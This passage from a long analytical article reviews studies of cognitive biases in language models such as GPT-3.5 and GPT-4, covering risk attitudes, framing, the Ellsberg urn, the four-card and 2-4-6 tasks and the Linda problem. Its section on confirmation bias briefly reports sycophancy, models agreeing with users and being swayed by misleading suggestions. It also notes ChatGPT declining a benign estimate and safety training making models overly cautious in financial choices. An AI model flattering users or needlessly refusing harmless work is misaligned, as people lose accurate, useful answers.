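
The next test offers a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, first as a gain and then as a loss. The gamble averages $3,200, so someone who maximises expected value should gamble when the money is a gain and accept the certain loss, but most people take the certain gain and gamble to avoid the certain loss.

Both models chose the certain loss in all three contexts. That option has the better expected value, but a model that simply avoided risk would also choose it, so the loss question can't show which of the two explains the choice. The gain question can help separate them because its safe option has the lower expected value. GPT-4 strongly preferred the certain gain in the Standard and Inventory contexts. GPT-3.5 had no clear preference in the Standard context and leaned towards the certain gain in the Inventory context.

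Chen and colleagues call the preference for the certain gain irrational, which is too strong for a question that doesn't mention the chooser's savings. Someone with square-root utility should take the certain $3,000 if they own less than about $1,500, and a more cautious person should take it even if they own more. A single risk-averse utility function can also explain both of GPT-4's choices in the Standard context, so they were consistent, though they may have been too cautious for a company.

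In the Operations context, both models gambled for the gain and accepted the certain loss, which were the choices with the higher expected value. But the gamble for the gain was an investment in a "comprehensive infrastructure upgrade", while the safe option was to keep the current capacity. The models may have chosen the upgrade for reasons other than the payoffs.

In the early round, ChatGPT chose each option on the gain question in four conversations and gave no preference in two. Some of its answers included the false claim that people tend to take the gamble because its expected value is higher.

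### Lives saved and lives lost

Framing means describing the same outcomes in different words. In the disease problem, an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. The first version offers a choice between a programme that saves 200 people and one that has a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. The second version describes the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people die, and under the other, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Both programmes leave an average of 200 survivors. Either is defensible, so the only mistake is to switch between them when the wording changes.

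People do switch, but GPT-4 preferred the certain option in both versions and all three contexts. GPT-3.5 didn't show a significant framing effect either, but its answers depended heavily on the setting. It chose the certain option in 90% of calls about the disease, 43% about a factory strike, and 7% about sales. There can be good reasons to take more risk with sales than with lives, but a manager who looked only at the framing result would miss how much GPT-3.5's advice varied.

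The strike vignette is also a poor test of framing, because its two versions describe different plans. The certain option is temporary labour and overtime in one version and modified production lines in the other. The risky option changes from using an outside manufacturer to negotiating with the union. A manager could reasonably prefer the certain option in one version and the risky option in the other.

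### The last bullet and the late supplier

Chen and colleagues tested probability weighting with a question about Russian roulette. The question is whether someone forced to play with a six-chamber gun would pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none. Each removal lowers the chance of death by 1/6, yet people would pay more to remove the last bullet. The researchers treat equal payment as the unbiased answer.

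Expected utility theory gives a different answer, as Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1979, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die before spending it. Suppose a player has $60,000, values each dollar equally, and doesn't care what happens to the money after death. With four bullets, the player has a 2/6 chance of surviving and keeping the $60,000, for an expected $20,000. Removing one bullet raises the chance of survival to 3/6, so the player could pay $20,000 for this and have the same expected amount (3/6 × $40,000 = $20,000). By the same calculation, the player should pay at most $10,000 to remove the last bullet, half as much as for the fourth.

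The Inventory version replaces bullets with late deliveries. Supplier X is late with a probability of 2/3, and Supplier Y with a probability of 1/6. The company can't make its product without components from both. A consultant can lower X's probability to 1/2 or Y's to zero. If the delays are independent, the probability that both suppliers deliver on time is:

Now: 1/3 × 5/6 = 27.8%

After improving X: 1/2 × 5/6 = 41.7%

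After improving Y: 1/3 × 1 = 33.3%

The company should pay more to improve X, because that adds 13.9 percentage points, while improving Y adds only 5.6. GPT-4 consistently gave this correct answer, but Chen and colleagues counted it as probability weighting in the opposite direction to people's.

The result holds even if the delays aren't independent. If the company improves Y, both deliveries arrive on time whenever X does, which is 1/3 of the time. If it improves X instead, X is late half the time and Y is late 1/6 of the time, so at least one is late at most 2/3 of the time. Production then runs on time at least 1/3 of the time, so improving X is never the worse choice.

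In the Operations version, a repair company sends one of six technicians at random to fix a machine, and an inexperienced technician has a 50% chance of running into complications. Training one technician lowers the chance of complications by 1/6 × 50%, or 8.3 percentage points, whether four technicians are inexperienced or only one is, so in this version it is correct to pay the same amount in both cases.

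| Version | Answer that the calculation supports | What GPT-4 favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette | Pay more to go from four bullets to three | Removing the last bullet |
| Suppliers | Pay more to improve X | Improving X |
| Technicians | Pay the same | Going from four inexperienced technicians to three |

GPT-4 was right in one of the three versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that Russian roulette triggered the model's safety training, and that in the business versions GPT-4 considered the whole operation. For the suppliers, a simpler explanation is that it identified the less reliable supplier as the bottleneck. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the technicians, because only one of them attends each breakdown.

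### An urn with unknown contents

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard test of ambiguity aversion in 1961. People bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown mix. They first choose between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second, because those bets have known chances of 1/3 and 2/3.

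These choices don't fit any single estimate of the chance of black. Someone who prefers red to black must think the chance of black is below 1/3. In the second choice, yellow wins under both bets, so they again differ only in red versus black. Preferring the bet on black or yellow therefore implies that the chance of black is above 1/3.

Some theorists don't accept that this is a mistake. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision rule under which each bet is valued by the worst mix consistent with the evidence. If the urn contains no black balls, a bet on black is worthless, while a bet on red has an expected value of $33.33. If it contains no yellow balls, a bet on red or yellow is worth $33.33, while one on black or yellow is worth $66.67. The rule therefore prescribes the choices that many people make.

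GPT-4 was ambiguity averse in the Standard context and in the Operations context, where a manufacturer has to prepare for one of three possible regulations. It was ambiguity seeking in the Inventory context, where an importer faces two choices. The first is between mangosteen, which has a 1/3 chance of becoming popular, and durian, which shares a 2/3 chance with rambutan. The second is between mangosteen with rambutan and durian with rambutan. GPT-4 favored durian more in the first choice than in the second, which is the opposite of what ambiguity aversion predicts.

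Knowing more about fruit wouldn't justify this shift, because rambutan is in both pairs. Someone who believes durian will be popular should favour it both times. Neither expected utility theory nor the worst-case rule supports GPT-4's choices. The wording may have confused the model, though, since the first question says the importer can afford two types of fruit but asks for only one.

GPT-3.5 often failed to account for the fact that the black and yellow balls always add up to 60. In the early round, ChatGPT's typical answer to the second question gave the bet on red or yellow an expected value of $100, as if all 60 non-red balls were yellow. Neuroscience News, which reprinted the journal's press release, reported that AI avoids risk and ambiguity. This description roughly fits GPT-4, apart from the exceptions above, but not GPT-3.5.

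### Fitting a utility function to a model

A few vignettes can't show how strong a model's risk aversion is. Ross and colleagues estimated it by having models choose between many gambles and a range of certain amounts, and finding the amount at which they switched. They first checked whether each model's choices had a consistent switching point. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, so it may be misleading to call GPT-3.5 risk-seeking.

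Ross and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 56 gambles and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were less risk averse than people about gains. GPT-4 was also risk averse about losses, which matches its choice of the certain $3,000 loss. GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking about losses, as people are. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted those of losses more than people do.

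Jia et al., in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs Under Uncertain Context*, found more human-like behavior in GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They report that the models were generally risk averse and loss averse and tended to overweight small probabilities, though to very different degrees. Both studies fitted utility models to GPT-4 Turbo's choices, so their different conclusions suggest that the estimates depend on the method.

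A model can also be consistent without being neutral towards risk. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and Liu (2025) describe tests in which GPT divided a budget between options involving risk, time, other people and food. Its choices were more consistent than people's, and its preferences varied less. "Rationality" here means consistency between choices, so even a very cautious model could score perfectly. GPT's scores fell when the researchers changed the context of the questions.

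### Reasoning models and conversational models

Newer reasoning models come much closer to maximising expected value. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, presented the sums as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. They measured how closely each model's choices matched the ones that maximise expected payoff.

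For the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation with this chooser was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5. For people, it was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The correlation between the conversational models and people was also low, at most 0.42.

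The conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places, which supports the concern about the order of the lotteries in the earlier study. They were also more sensitive than people to the difference between gains and losses. GPT-4's consistent answers to the disease problem may therefore be weak evidence about framing in general, because that problem is famous, whereas Ge and colleagues deliberately avoided copying well-known questions.

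Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains why some models come closer than others to maximising expected payoff. For example, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B came much closer than the ordinary chat version, which behaved like the other conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The researchers suggest that a model without mathematical training may write more without reasoning any better.

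Managers rarely know exact probabilities, so Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The choices of all the leading models then moved further from expected value. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but very large for the conversational models. A test with stated odds can therefore overstate how well a model would decide from a sales history.

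The study also shows that an estimate of risk aversion can depend heavily on the formula used. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices, and both fitted about equally well. On a scale where 1 means neutral towards risk and values near 0 mean strong risk aversion, people scored 0.87 under one version and 0.04 under the other.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried many kinds of utility function on six small open models. The best one predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 60% result seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' study, in which reasoning models were predictable. One possible reason is that some of the lotteries had equal expected values, so a model that only compared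 expected values would have had no basis for choosing.

### Does a model keep the same attitude to risk?

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stable attitudes to risk. The models steered a drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers then compared how boldly the models acted when they gave the same danger rating, to distinguish models that underestimate a risk from those that recognize it and take it anyway.

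Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The perfect agreement that Sun and colleagues report depends on leaving Grok 4 out. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is only 0.33, which isn't statistically significant. Even a stable order would show only that a model stays bolder than some models and more cautious than others; the amount of risk it takes could still vary between tasks.

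The models also varied less than the 100 human participants, which Sun and colleagues attribute to alignment training. But six models would probably span a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups were equally diverse, and the experiment didn't compare models before and after such training.

A direct instruction can considerably change a model's attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues gave six models a 13-question risk survey from financial planning, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. With neutral instructions, all six had average scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 25.6 to 42.2 when it was told to be aggressive and fell to 14.7 when it was told to be cautious. The base models, which had no instruction tuning, shifted less.

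GPT-4 was harder to steer in Ross and colleagues' gambling task. Telling it to seek or avoid risk, or asking it to reason step by step, had little reliable effect. A single worked example changed its choices, but giving it one example with a gain and one with a loss often confused it. The survey questions may be easier to influence because a model can pick the answer that sounds boldest, while the gambling task requires it to apply a risk attitude to dozens of separate sums.

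### How safety training affects risk taking

Training a model to be safe can also make it financially cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model with little previous alignment training. They trained versions of it to be harmless, helpful or honest, and one version to be all three. When asked about its attitude to risk, the original model mostly answered that it was risk-neutral, while the version trained to be all three gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time.

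The training also changed how the models invested. In one question, they chose how much of $10 to put into an asset that was equally likely to double in value or become worthless. Investing nothing is reasonable because the average profit is zero. But the trained models also chose more conservative mixes of an American share index fund and government bonds, and telling them to love risk didn't easily reverse the shift.

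In another task, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much the companies planned to invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version with all three kinds of training. The lower scores are a problem of belief as well as preference, since the task was to predict what the companies would do. Training for one of the three qualities improved the predictions, but the combined version's scores no longer significantly predicted investment on their own.

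These results may not apply to larger commercial models, whose training is much broader. They also can't explain by themselves why GPT-4 was more cautious than GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had used human feedback on both. Ge and colleagues compared open models at successive stages of training. They found no systematic effect on risky choices when models were taught which responses people prefer. They suspect that the earlier stage, in which a model imitates example answers, matters more.

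Developers can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues chose a utility function, used it to generate answers to lottery questions, and trained models on those answers. This changed the models' choices more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt did. Once a company has decided how much risk it will tolerate, it could use this method to match a model to that tolerance.

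## Confirmation bias and the conjunction fallacy: logical errors inside a story

The four-card task and the Linda problem have answers that follow from logic alone, unlike the choice between a safer and a riskier lottery, where the right answer depends on who is choosing. GPT-4 did badly on both tasks. Chen and colleagues classify its errors on the cards as confirmation bias and its errors about Linda as the conjunction fallacy.

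Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits a belief rather than evidence that could refute it. For example, a manager who believes that discounts raise sales might check only the weeks with high sales for discounts. This search would miss any weeks with a discount and poor sales, which would count against the belief.

### Four cards and one rule

The psychologist Peter Wason published the four-card task in 1966. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it.

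| Card | What on the back would break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An odd number | Yes |
| K | Nothing, because the rule says nothing about consonants | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because a consonant may also have an even number | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes |

The answer is therefore E and 7. Of the 18 people in Wason's experiment, eight chose E and 4, four chose only E, and nobody chose E and 7. In later experiments, usually fewer than 10% of people got it right (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

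Chen and colleagues counted turning over E and 4, or E alone, as confirmation bias. There are 15 ways to turn over at least one of four cards, so random choices would produce one of these two answers 2 times in 15, or in 4 of 30 calls. Both models gave them more often than that in all three contexts. The weakest of the six results, with a p-value of about 0.004, corresponds to 10 of 30 calls. In the other five, confirming answers were the most common kind.

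GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on this task. Live Science quotes the published paper as saying that GPT-4 "always gave biased responses". If that means all 30 calls in the Standard context, the reported test statistic implies that GPT-3.5 gave biased responses in 18 of 30. The gap was also significant in the Inventory context, but not in the Operations context. In the Inventory context, GPT-3.5 made many errors that people don't typically make.

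In the early round, ChatGPT chose E and 4 in four conversations and E alone in another four. In the other two, it suggested turning over one of two cards, and one of those suggestions included an A, which wasn't among the cards.

### The same rule in a warehouse

The Operations version replaces the cards with four storage areas, labelled P (perishable items), NP (non-perishable items), T (temperature-controlled) and NT (not temperature-controlled). The rule is that every area with perishable items must be temperature-controlled. The manager should inspect P, which might not be temperature-controlled, and NT, which might contain perishable items. Area T can't break the rule, whatever is in it.

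People usually find this kind of rule easier. Abe and colleagues give the example of a nurse who must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Most people can see that they should check the nurse without gloves, although this card has the same logical role as the 7. Some psychologists think people have a special, perhaps evolved, ability to reason about obligations. A simpler possibility is that people already know what breaking the rule looks like, so they don't have to work it out.

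The warehouse context didn't help GPT-4, whose error rate was high in all three contexts. This is surprising because Abe and colleagues found that all nine open models they tested did better with rules about duties than with arbitrary rules, such as one linking multiples of 3 to musical instruments. With a plain prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 99% of the problems about duties and 60% of the arbitrary ones, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 100% and 70%. Both reasoning models did far better than most people on the arbitrary problems. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, solved 12.5% of them.

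The warehouse question may have failed to help GPT-4 because of its wording. A reader could assume that area P holds all the perishable items, and then inspecting P alone would be enough. Chen and colleagues would count that answer as confirmation bias. The labels P, NP, T and NT also make the question look more like a logic puzzle than a familiar workplace problem.

### Choosing the cards that the rule names

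Choosing E alone is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because an odd number on the back of E would refute the rule. Someone who turns over only E has made one of the two necessary checks and missed the other. Turning over the 4 is the only choice that looks like a search for confirmation, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models did this in the main round.

Even choosing E and 4 has another explanation. In the 1970s, the psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed that people have a "matching bias", which leads them to just pick the cards that match what is named in the rule. The rule is about vowels and even numbers, so they pick E and 4.

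The two explanations predict different choices when a "not" is added to the rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side does *not* have an even number on the other. A vowel with an even number would break this rule, so E and 4 is the correct answer. Someone looking for confirmation should switch to E and 7, while someone matching cards to the words in the rule should still choose E and 4. People tend to keep choosing E and 4, which supports matching bias.

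Abe and colleagues tested this on their nine models, using 160 problems with a "not" in the first half of the rule, the second half, both or neither. On rules about duties without a "not", for example, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card equivalent to the 4, which can only confirm the rule, in 45% of problems. When the second half of the rule contained a "not", it chose the confirming card in 5% of problems and the card named in the rule, which was now the correct one, in 95%. A model with a confirmation bias would have chosen the confirming card often in both cases.

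The other models mostly showed the same pattern, except that on arbitrary rules the four reasoning models' needless choices tended to be cards that the rule did not name. Card position may also have affected the results. In the published examples, the two named cards are always first and third in the list, so a model that favored those positions would appear to have a matching bias. This is a real concern because GPT-3 changed its answer to the four-card task when Binz and Schulz reordered the cards.

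Chen and colleagues didn't use a rule containing "not", so their results can't distinguish confirmation bias from matching bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave clearly wrong answers that resembled people's, but the models could have been just matching the words in the rule.

### When checking the 4 would be sensible

In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people's choices in the four-card task would be sensible in everyday life. Most everyday rules cover far more cases than anyone can check, so the best strategy is to check the cases likely to be most informative.

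Suppose a manager suspects that a certain battery causes every phone containing it to fail. Ten percent of all phones have this battery, and 20% of all phones fail. The manager sees a 50% chance that the suspicion is right and a 50% chance that the battery has nothing to do with the failures. The table shows, for each kind of phone, how many bits of information the manager can expect to gain by checking one. One bit would settle the question.

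| Phone to check | Possible finding | Chance if the battery always causes failure | Chance if it has no effect | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the battery | It failed | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Failed | It has the battery | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Works | It has the battery | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Has another battery | It failed | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

Checking a failed phone corresponds to turning over the 4, and checking a working phone to turning over the 7. A working phone with the battery would refute the suspicion, but such phones are rare even if the suspicion is wrong, so checking a failed phone is almost three times as informative as checking a working one. The ranking in the table also matches how often people choose each kind of card.

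This argument depends on both properties being rare. About a fifth of the letters in the alphabet are vowels, but half of all numbers are even, so the 7 is about three times as informative as the 4. For the argument to explain why people choose the 4, they would have to be applying a habit from everyday life to a puzzle it doesn't fit. If the rule is only about the four cards on the table, turning over the 4 is useless regardless of how rare the properties are.

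The argument is even weaker for the warehouse, where the manager is trying to catch violations of a rule rather than find out whether a general claim is true. A temperature-controlled area can't violate the rule, so if GPT-4 chose area T, the argument doesn't justify that choice.

### Finding a hidden rule

An older Wason task, from 1960, is closer to the definition of confirmation bias because people have to form a belief and then test it. The experimenter tells them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fits. Many people guess that the rule is even numbers increasing by two, and test it with sets like 8, 10, 12. The answer is always yes, because the actual rule is any three increasing numbers. They can discover that their guess is too narrow only by trying a set that breaks it, such as 1, 2, 3.

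Of Wason's 29 participants, six got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it eventually. The six who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that did not fit their current guess for every set that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing a guess with examples that fit it can be useful, because such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. If the guess is any increasing numbers and the rule is even numbers increasing by two, then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule. This strategy works poorly in Wason's task because the hidden rule is broader than almost any guess people make.

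*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a version of the task with new rules, such as "all three numbers are odd" or "the middle number is the largest". Each model made a guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted it, repeating this up to 45 times. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Found the rule | Tests that broke its guess, per test that fitted it |
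|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 41% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 |

Like the people who got the rule wrong at first, all the models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess. Models that tried more often to refute their guesses also tended to find the rule more often. But when Qwen3-32B and the two smaller Qwen3 models reasoned first, they found more rules even though a smaller share of their tests could contradict their guesses. Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

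The success rates are generous, because a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even one it later abandoned. The ratio is also a rough measure of bias, because a test that fits a guess can sometimes refute it. Many of the hidden rules cover only some of the cases that fit the likely guesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two methods that psychologists developed for people. In the first, the model looks for two rules, one for sets called "DAX" and another for all other sets, called "MED". A set that breaks the DAX rule then counts as an example of MED rather than a failure. This method raised the average success rate of the six models that reasoned first from 42% to 57%, but lowered the average for the five that answered directly from 19% to 13%. The second method tells the model to propose numbers that are opposite to its last set in some way. It was more reliable and never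 lowered a model's success rate.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the original task. The model sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to discover that the rule is a broader category, such as animals. It states its current guess before each test, so researchers can check whether the test could have refuted that guess. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in over half of the tests, so only an item outside the guessed category could have refuted it.

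GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of the 12 models, found the rule in 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests tried to confirm its guess. For the models without long reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests tried to confirm the guess, and the best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, found the rule in 41% of games. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since the small reasoning model GPT-5 Nano found the rule in only 12% of games.

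Confirmation bias was not the only cause of failure. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about spelling, for example that every word started with the same letter. Stronger models usually tested their guesses better than weaker ones, but Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't give people the same games, so the results don't show whether the models test guesses better than people do.

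### Defending a view and agreeing with a user

People also show confirmation bias when they judge evidence others have collected. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing.

Chen and colleagues didn't test this kind of bias, which is harder to test in a language model because an independent call includes no earlier view from the model. A researcher could first prompt the model to argue for a view, then show it two studies that used the same method but got opposite results, and repeat the test in a new conversation with the results swapped. Huang and colleagues' benchmark has a category for biases in evaluating evidence, but the questions they chose for it test for stereotypes.

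Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, can look like confirmation bias, but a sycophantic model favors the user's hypothesis rather than its own. If an error disappears when the user's opinion is removed from the question, it was probably caused by sycophancy. In the four-card task, the user asks whether the rule is true or false without giving an opinion, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's errors there.

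The causes may differ too. Huang and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to RLHF, and they class it separately, with biases that come from how developers train models. Raters who prefer answers that agree with them reward agreement directly, but they have no similar reason to reward turning over the 4.

Sycophancy can also damage reasoning that is otherwise sound. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models probability problems and added misleading suggestions to some of the prompts. The suggestions affected every model and lowered performance by up to 34%.

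In practice, it may be impossible to tell which bias produced an answer, or whether any did. If a manager asks a model for evidence that a new supplier is better than the old one, a one-sided list could come from confirmation bias, sycophancy, or doing what the manager asked.

### Linda and the bank tellers

The conjunction fallacy is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The probability of both *A* and *B* is:

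P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A* is true)

The last term can't be more than 1, so the result can't be more than P(*A*). If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and a 90% chance of being a feminist if she is a bank teller, she has a 4.5% chance of being both.

Linda's description makes her sound like a feminist and not like a bank teller. The usual explanation for the fallacy is that people judge how well each statement fits her instead of how probable it is. "Bank teller and active in the feminist movement" fits her better than "bank teller", because half of it sounds like her. In the original study, 85% of people ranked the feminist statement first of the three, the combined statement second and the bank teller statement last.

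Chen and colleagues used the original list of eight statements, including fillers such as "Linda is a psychiatric social worker." Their Inventory version describes a clothing factory known for its sustainable practices. One statement says that the factory specialises in acid-washed denim, and another adds that it uses only organic cotton and other eco-friendly materials. In the Operations version, a shirt advertised as eco-friendly may come from a fast-fashion retailer, or from both a fast-fashion retailer and a sustainable line.

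GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 committed the conjunction fallacy significantly more often than Chen and colleagues' chance rate in every combination of model and context except GPT-3.5 in the Inventory context. The p-values below 0.0001 imply that the fallacy appeared in at least 21 of 30 rankings, or 70%, which is not far below the human figure of 85%.

However, the chance rate of one in three that Chen and colleagues use seems to be wrong. They count a ranking as a violation if the combined statement is above either of its parts. A random ranking avoids this only if the combined statement comes last of the three, which happens one time in three. The chance of a violation is therefore two in three, or 20 of 30 rankings, so the p-values alone don't show that the models did worse than random ordering.

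The correction also changes the result for GPT-3.5 in the Inventory context. Its reported p-value of 0.415 corresponds to 11 violations in 30 replies, which is about what the researchers expected by chance but far below the corrected figure of 20. Unless many of the other replies were incomplete rankings, which the study counts separately, GPT-3.5 did better than chance on this question.

The early round is stronger evidence of the fallacy. In all ten conversations, ChatGPT ranked the three statements in the same order as most people. A random ranking would produce that order one time in six, so ten in a row is very unlikely to be chance.

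### Counting bank tellers instead

Some critics think the Linda problem makes people look less logical than they are. Someone who sees both statements in one list may assume that "bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, ranking it last is reasonable. A language model could have learned this reading from human text.

Asking for numbers makes the question clearer. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler asked people to imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description and say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Only 22% gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers. Thinking about groups of people makes it easier to see that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

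ChatGPT tended to refuse to estimate the numbers, so Chen and colleagues called the number of bank tellers *X* and the number of feminist bank tellers *Y*, and asked how the two were related. On this reworded Linda problem, also used in the overconfidence test, ChatGPT correctly answered that *X* is at least as large as *Y* in only 2 of 10 conversations. In a typical wrong answer, it claimed that *Y* could be larger because some feminists aren't bank tellers. But *Y* counts only women who are both, so this is a logical mistake that ambiguity in the question can't explain.

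Chen and colleagues conclude that the new wording helped ChatGPT less than it helps people, but the two results aren't really comparable. Fiedler's participants gave two numbers, and the error was to give a higher number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. In its eight wrong answers, ChatGPT failed to recognise that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers, but it didn't rank the feminist bank tellers higher.

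### Linda in newer models

Some models released soon after GPT-4 could solve a conjunction problem. Bini and colleagues included such a problem among their ten belief-based questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten.

A model that answers the original problem correctly may still fail a new version of it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a specialised model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 calls. When the researchers changed the story but kept the same structure, with a job and membership of an activist group, it was wrong in all 500 calls, with an average confidence of about 95%.

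The 500 calls show only that Jev was consistent on one question, so the researchers wrote 30 more. Jev answered these incorrectly 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven of the questions and always wrong on nine. It was right 40% of the time when the combined statement came first and 52% when it came second. On two questions, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Jev makes fast decisions without writing out its reasoning, so these results may not apply to reasoning models. But reasoning models can have trouble with the Linda problem too. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description gives the answer, and neither option combines two claims. Yet the paper uses the response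 of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium", one of several ways a familiar puzzle can interfere with solving an easier one.

### Why the disease problem was easier

GPT-4 answered the disease problem correctly every time, although its arithmetic is harder than anything in the Linda problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models do well when a question makes the numbers explicit and badly when they have to work out its logical structure. The disease problem gives its rates as numbers, which makes it clear that Bayes' rule applies, whereas the Linda problem contains no probabilities and is mostly a description of a person.

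A text predictor could easily commit this fallacy, because in ordinary writing a description of someone's student activism often leads to a statement about their politics. A model may therefore favor the statement that best continues the story. Avoiding the fallacy requires ignoring almost all of the description of Linda and recognizing that one statement contains the other.

But hidden structure can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 failed the four-card task, which gives its rule in full, and ChatGPT usually failed the question about *X* and *Y*, which describes both groups precisely. The disease problem also has the advantage of a standard method taught in textbooks. The models may have needed a familiar method as much as explicit numbers.

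Avena and colleagues' results support this. All their problems were explicitly about probability. The eight models averaged 96% on standard exercises, but only 59% on problems designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong. Performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers reworded well-known problems to disguise them.

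## Repeated business decisions: ordering stock, betting and judging staff

Chen and colleagues put each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in isolation. A company that uses a model to order stock asks it the same kind of question every week and can tell it what customers bought last time. This feedback could correct a bias, or create a new one if the model treats random sales as a trend. Errors also add up. In the Inventory version of the lottery, the safer order quantity earned $250 less on average, so choosing it every week would earn $13,000 less over a year. A model that has lost money may also take more risk to win it back, which can't be tested with a single vignette.

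### How much stock to order

The newsvendor problem is the standard textbook model of ordering under uncertainty. A seller has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Leftover copies are worthless the next day, and if the copies run out, the seller misses sales.

Ordering one copy too few costs the profit on a missed sale, called the underage cost. Ordering one too many costs whatever the seller paid for it, called the overage cost. Suppose the seller has ordered *q* copies and is considering one more. If *F(q)* is the probability that demand is *q* or lower, the extra copy goes unsold with probability *F(q)* and sells with probability 1 − *F(q)*. It is worth ordering as long as:

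(1 − *F(q)*) × underage cost > *F(q)* × overage cost

At the best order, *Q*, the two sides are equal, so:

*F(Q)* = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost)

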